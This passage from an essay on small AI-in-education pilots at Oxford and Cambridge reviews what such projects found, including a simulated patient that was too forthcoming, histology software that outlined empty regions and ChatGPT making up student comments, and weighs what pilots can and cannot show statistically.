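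The teams did find many faults without the expense of a larger trial. The simulated patient volunteered too much information, so students had less practice in asking for it, and it was too polite to play an angry patient. Its transcripts were also unreliable, which made the automatic feedback unreliable. This matters for the Cambridge physics team, whose system will work from recordings. *Brainard the Fox (Interactive Bibliography Tool)*, from Oxford's Centre for Teaching and Learning, reports that a colleague who tried the history guide showed how easily it could produce the content of an essay, which its makers had wanted to avoid. *AI-assisted Annotations for Histology*, also from the Centre, describes software for outlining cells on microscope slides that did well on muscle but outlined empty regions in part of the pituitary gland. The team found this problem before any student saw it.

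Weatherhead's psychology team could learn the most from the reproducibility project. Its tool checks a research paper against a list of standards, and students check the AI's judgements. Students ran into crashes and confusing quotations, and were reluctant to trust claims they couldn't trace to the paper. The reproducibility team rebuilt the tool with a viewer that links each judgement to the relevant sentences. The team thought the most promising moments in the workshop were when students noticed that the AI was wrong and could say why.

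In the project on course feedback, staff hoped that ChatGPT would save time by summarising students' comments. It overlooked some comments, misclassified others and made some up, so staff had to check everything, and the work took longer than before. They also did not produce the working example they had planned to share with other departments. The team deserves credit for publishing this useful result, but the published report still has placeholders where the final evaluation results should be. This suggests that Cambridge teams should set aside time for writing before their projects end.

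### Whether small pilots are worth running

The case against programmes like these is that they are too weak and too slow to guide policy. They are weak because the numbers are small, and people can also give small pilots too much weight. *Critical and Responsible AI Integration for Undergraduates*, from AIEOU, an Oxford group that studies AI in education, describes a conference talk on the foundation-year project as offering a "grounded, evidence-based perspective" on responsible AI use. The project had five students, and nobody tested what they had learned.

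Universities also make large decisions without waiting for such evidence. Oxford chose to give all its staff and students ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities, after a year-long pilot with 750 academics, researchers and professional staff, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5-powered ChatGPT Edu comes to Oxford staff and students*. The pilot was far larger than any of the 12 projects, but it included only staff.

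In November 2026, months before any Cambridge team could have results, the Office for Students, which regulates English universities, published *Making AI work for students* with Advance HE, a charity that works on university teaching. They had heard from more than 300 students and staff at over 120 institutions between June and September. Students often didn't know whether they could use AI in assessed work, and institutions usually couldn't establish whether someone had broken the rules. The two organisations concluded that secure assessments, which are designed to prevent the use of AI, will often be the most effective. They were more cautious about assessments that include AI, which they said need careful design to remain valid.

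In *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026), the Office for Students found that AI's effect on learning depends on how students use it. AI can help them find gaps in their understanding, or replace the struggle they need in order to learn. This agrees with the trials described earlier, but it rests on conversations and other published work, so it doesn't show how large either effect is. The researchers used roundtables, interviews and an online survey, which are good ways to learn what universities are doing but a poor test of whether it works.

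The report also suggests that AI may particularly help students who are neurodivergent, have a disability or speak English as a second language. A Cambridge pilot would be too small to test this well. If each group of 30 included six such students, a comparison of just those students could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.6 standard deviations or larger.

Defenders of small pilots can reply that the pilots had other purposes besides measuring the average effect on learning. Oxford's course guide chatbot was due to go to all the department's students in autumn 2025, and the foundation-year team published a guide that other teachers can adapt. Some questions also need very few people. A handful of staff were enough to show that ChatGPT wasn't saving them time on course feedback, and ten conversations may be enough to show that a coach gives away answers.

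Pilots can also help researchers plan larger trials by showing how many students agree to take part, how many use the tool, how long marking takes and whether the test is too easy. They are much less useful for predicting the size of the effect, because the estimate could be wrong by half a standard deviation in either direction. The larger trial could involve several universities, as a current programme on marking does. *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), from Jisc, the UK's education technology agency, describes a year-long pilot with colleges and universities on whether AI can reduce marking in a way that people accept.

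I find the defence convincing for tools and materials, but not for claims about learning. A Tripos that has to write its AI rules for 2027–28 can use a law toolkit that works or a warning about bad transcripts. It shouldn't change its rules because 30 students did slightly better than 30 others. But if a team repeats its trial with the same test for four years, it will have 120 students in each group and be able to detect an effect of about 0.36. Four departments with comparable courses could reach the same numbers in one year if they agreed on the test beforehand.
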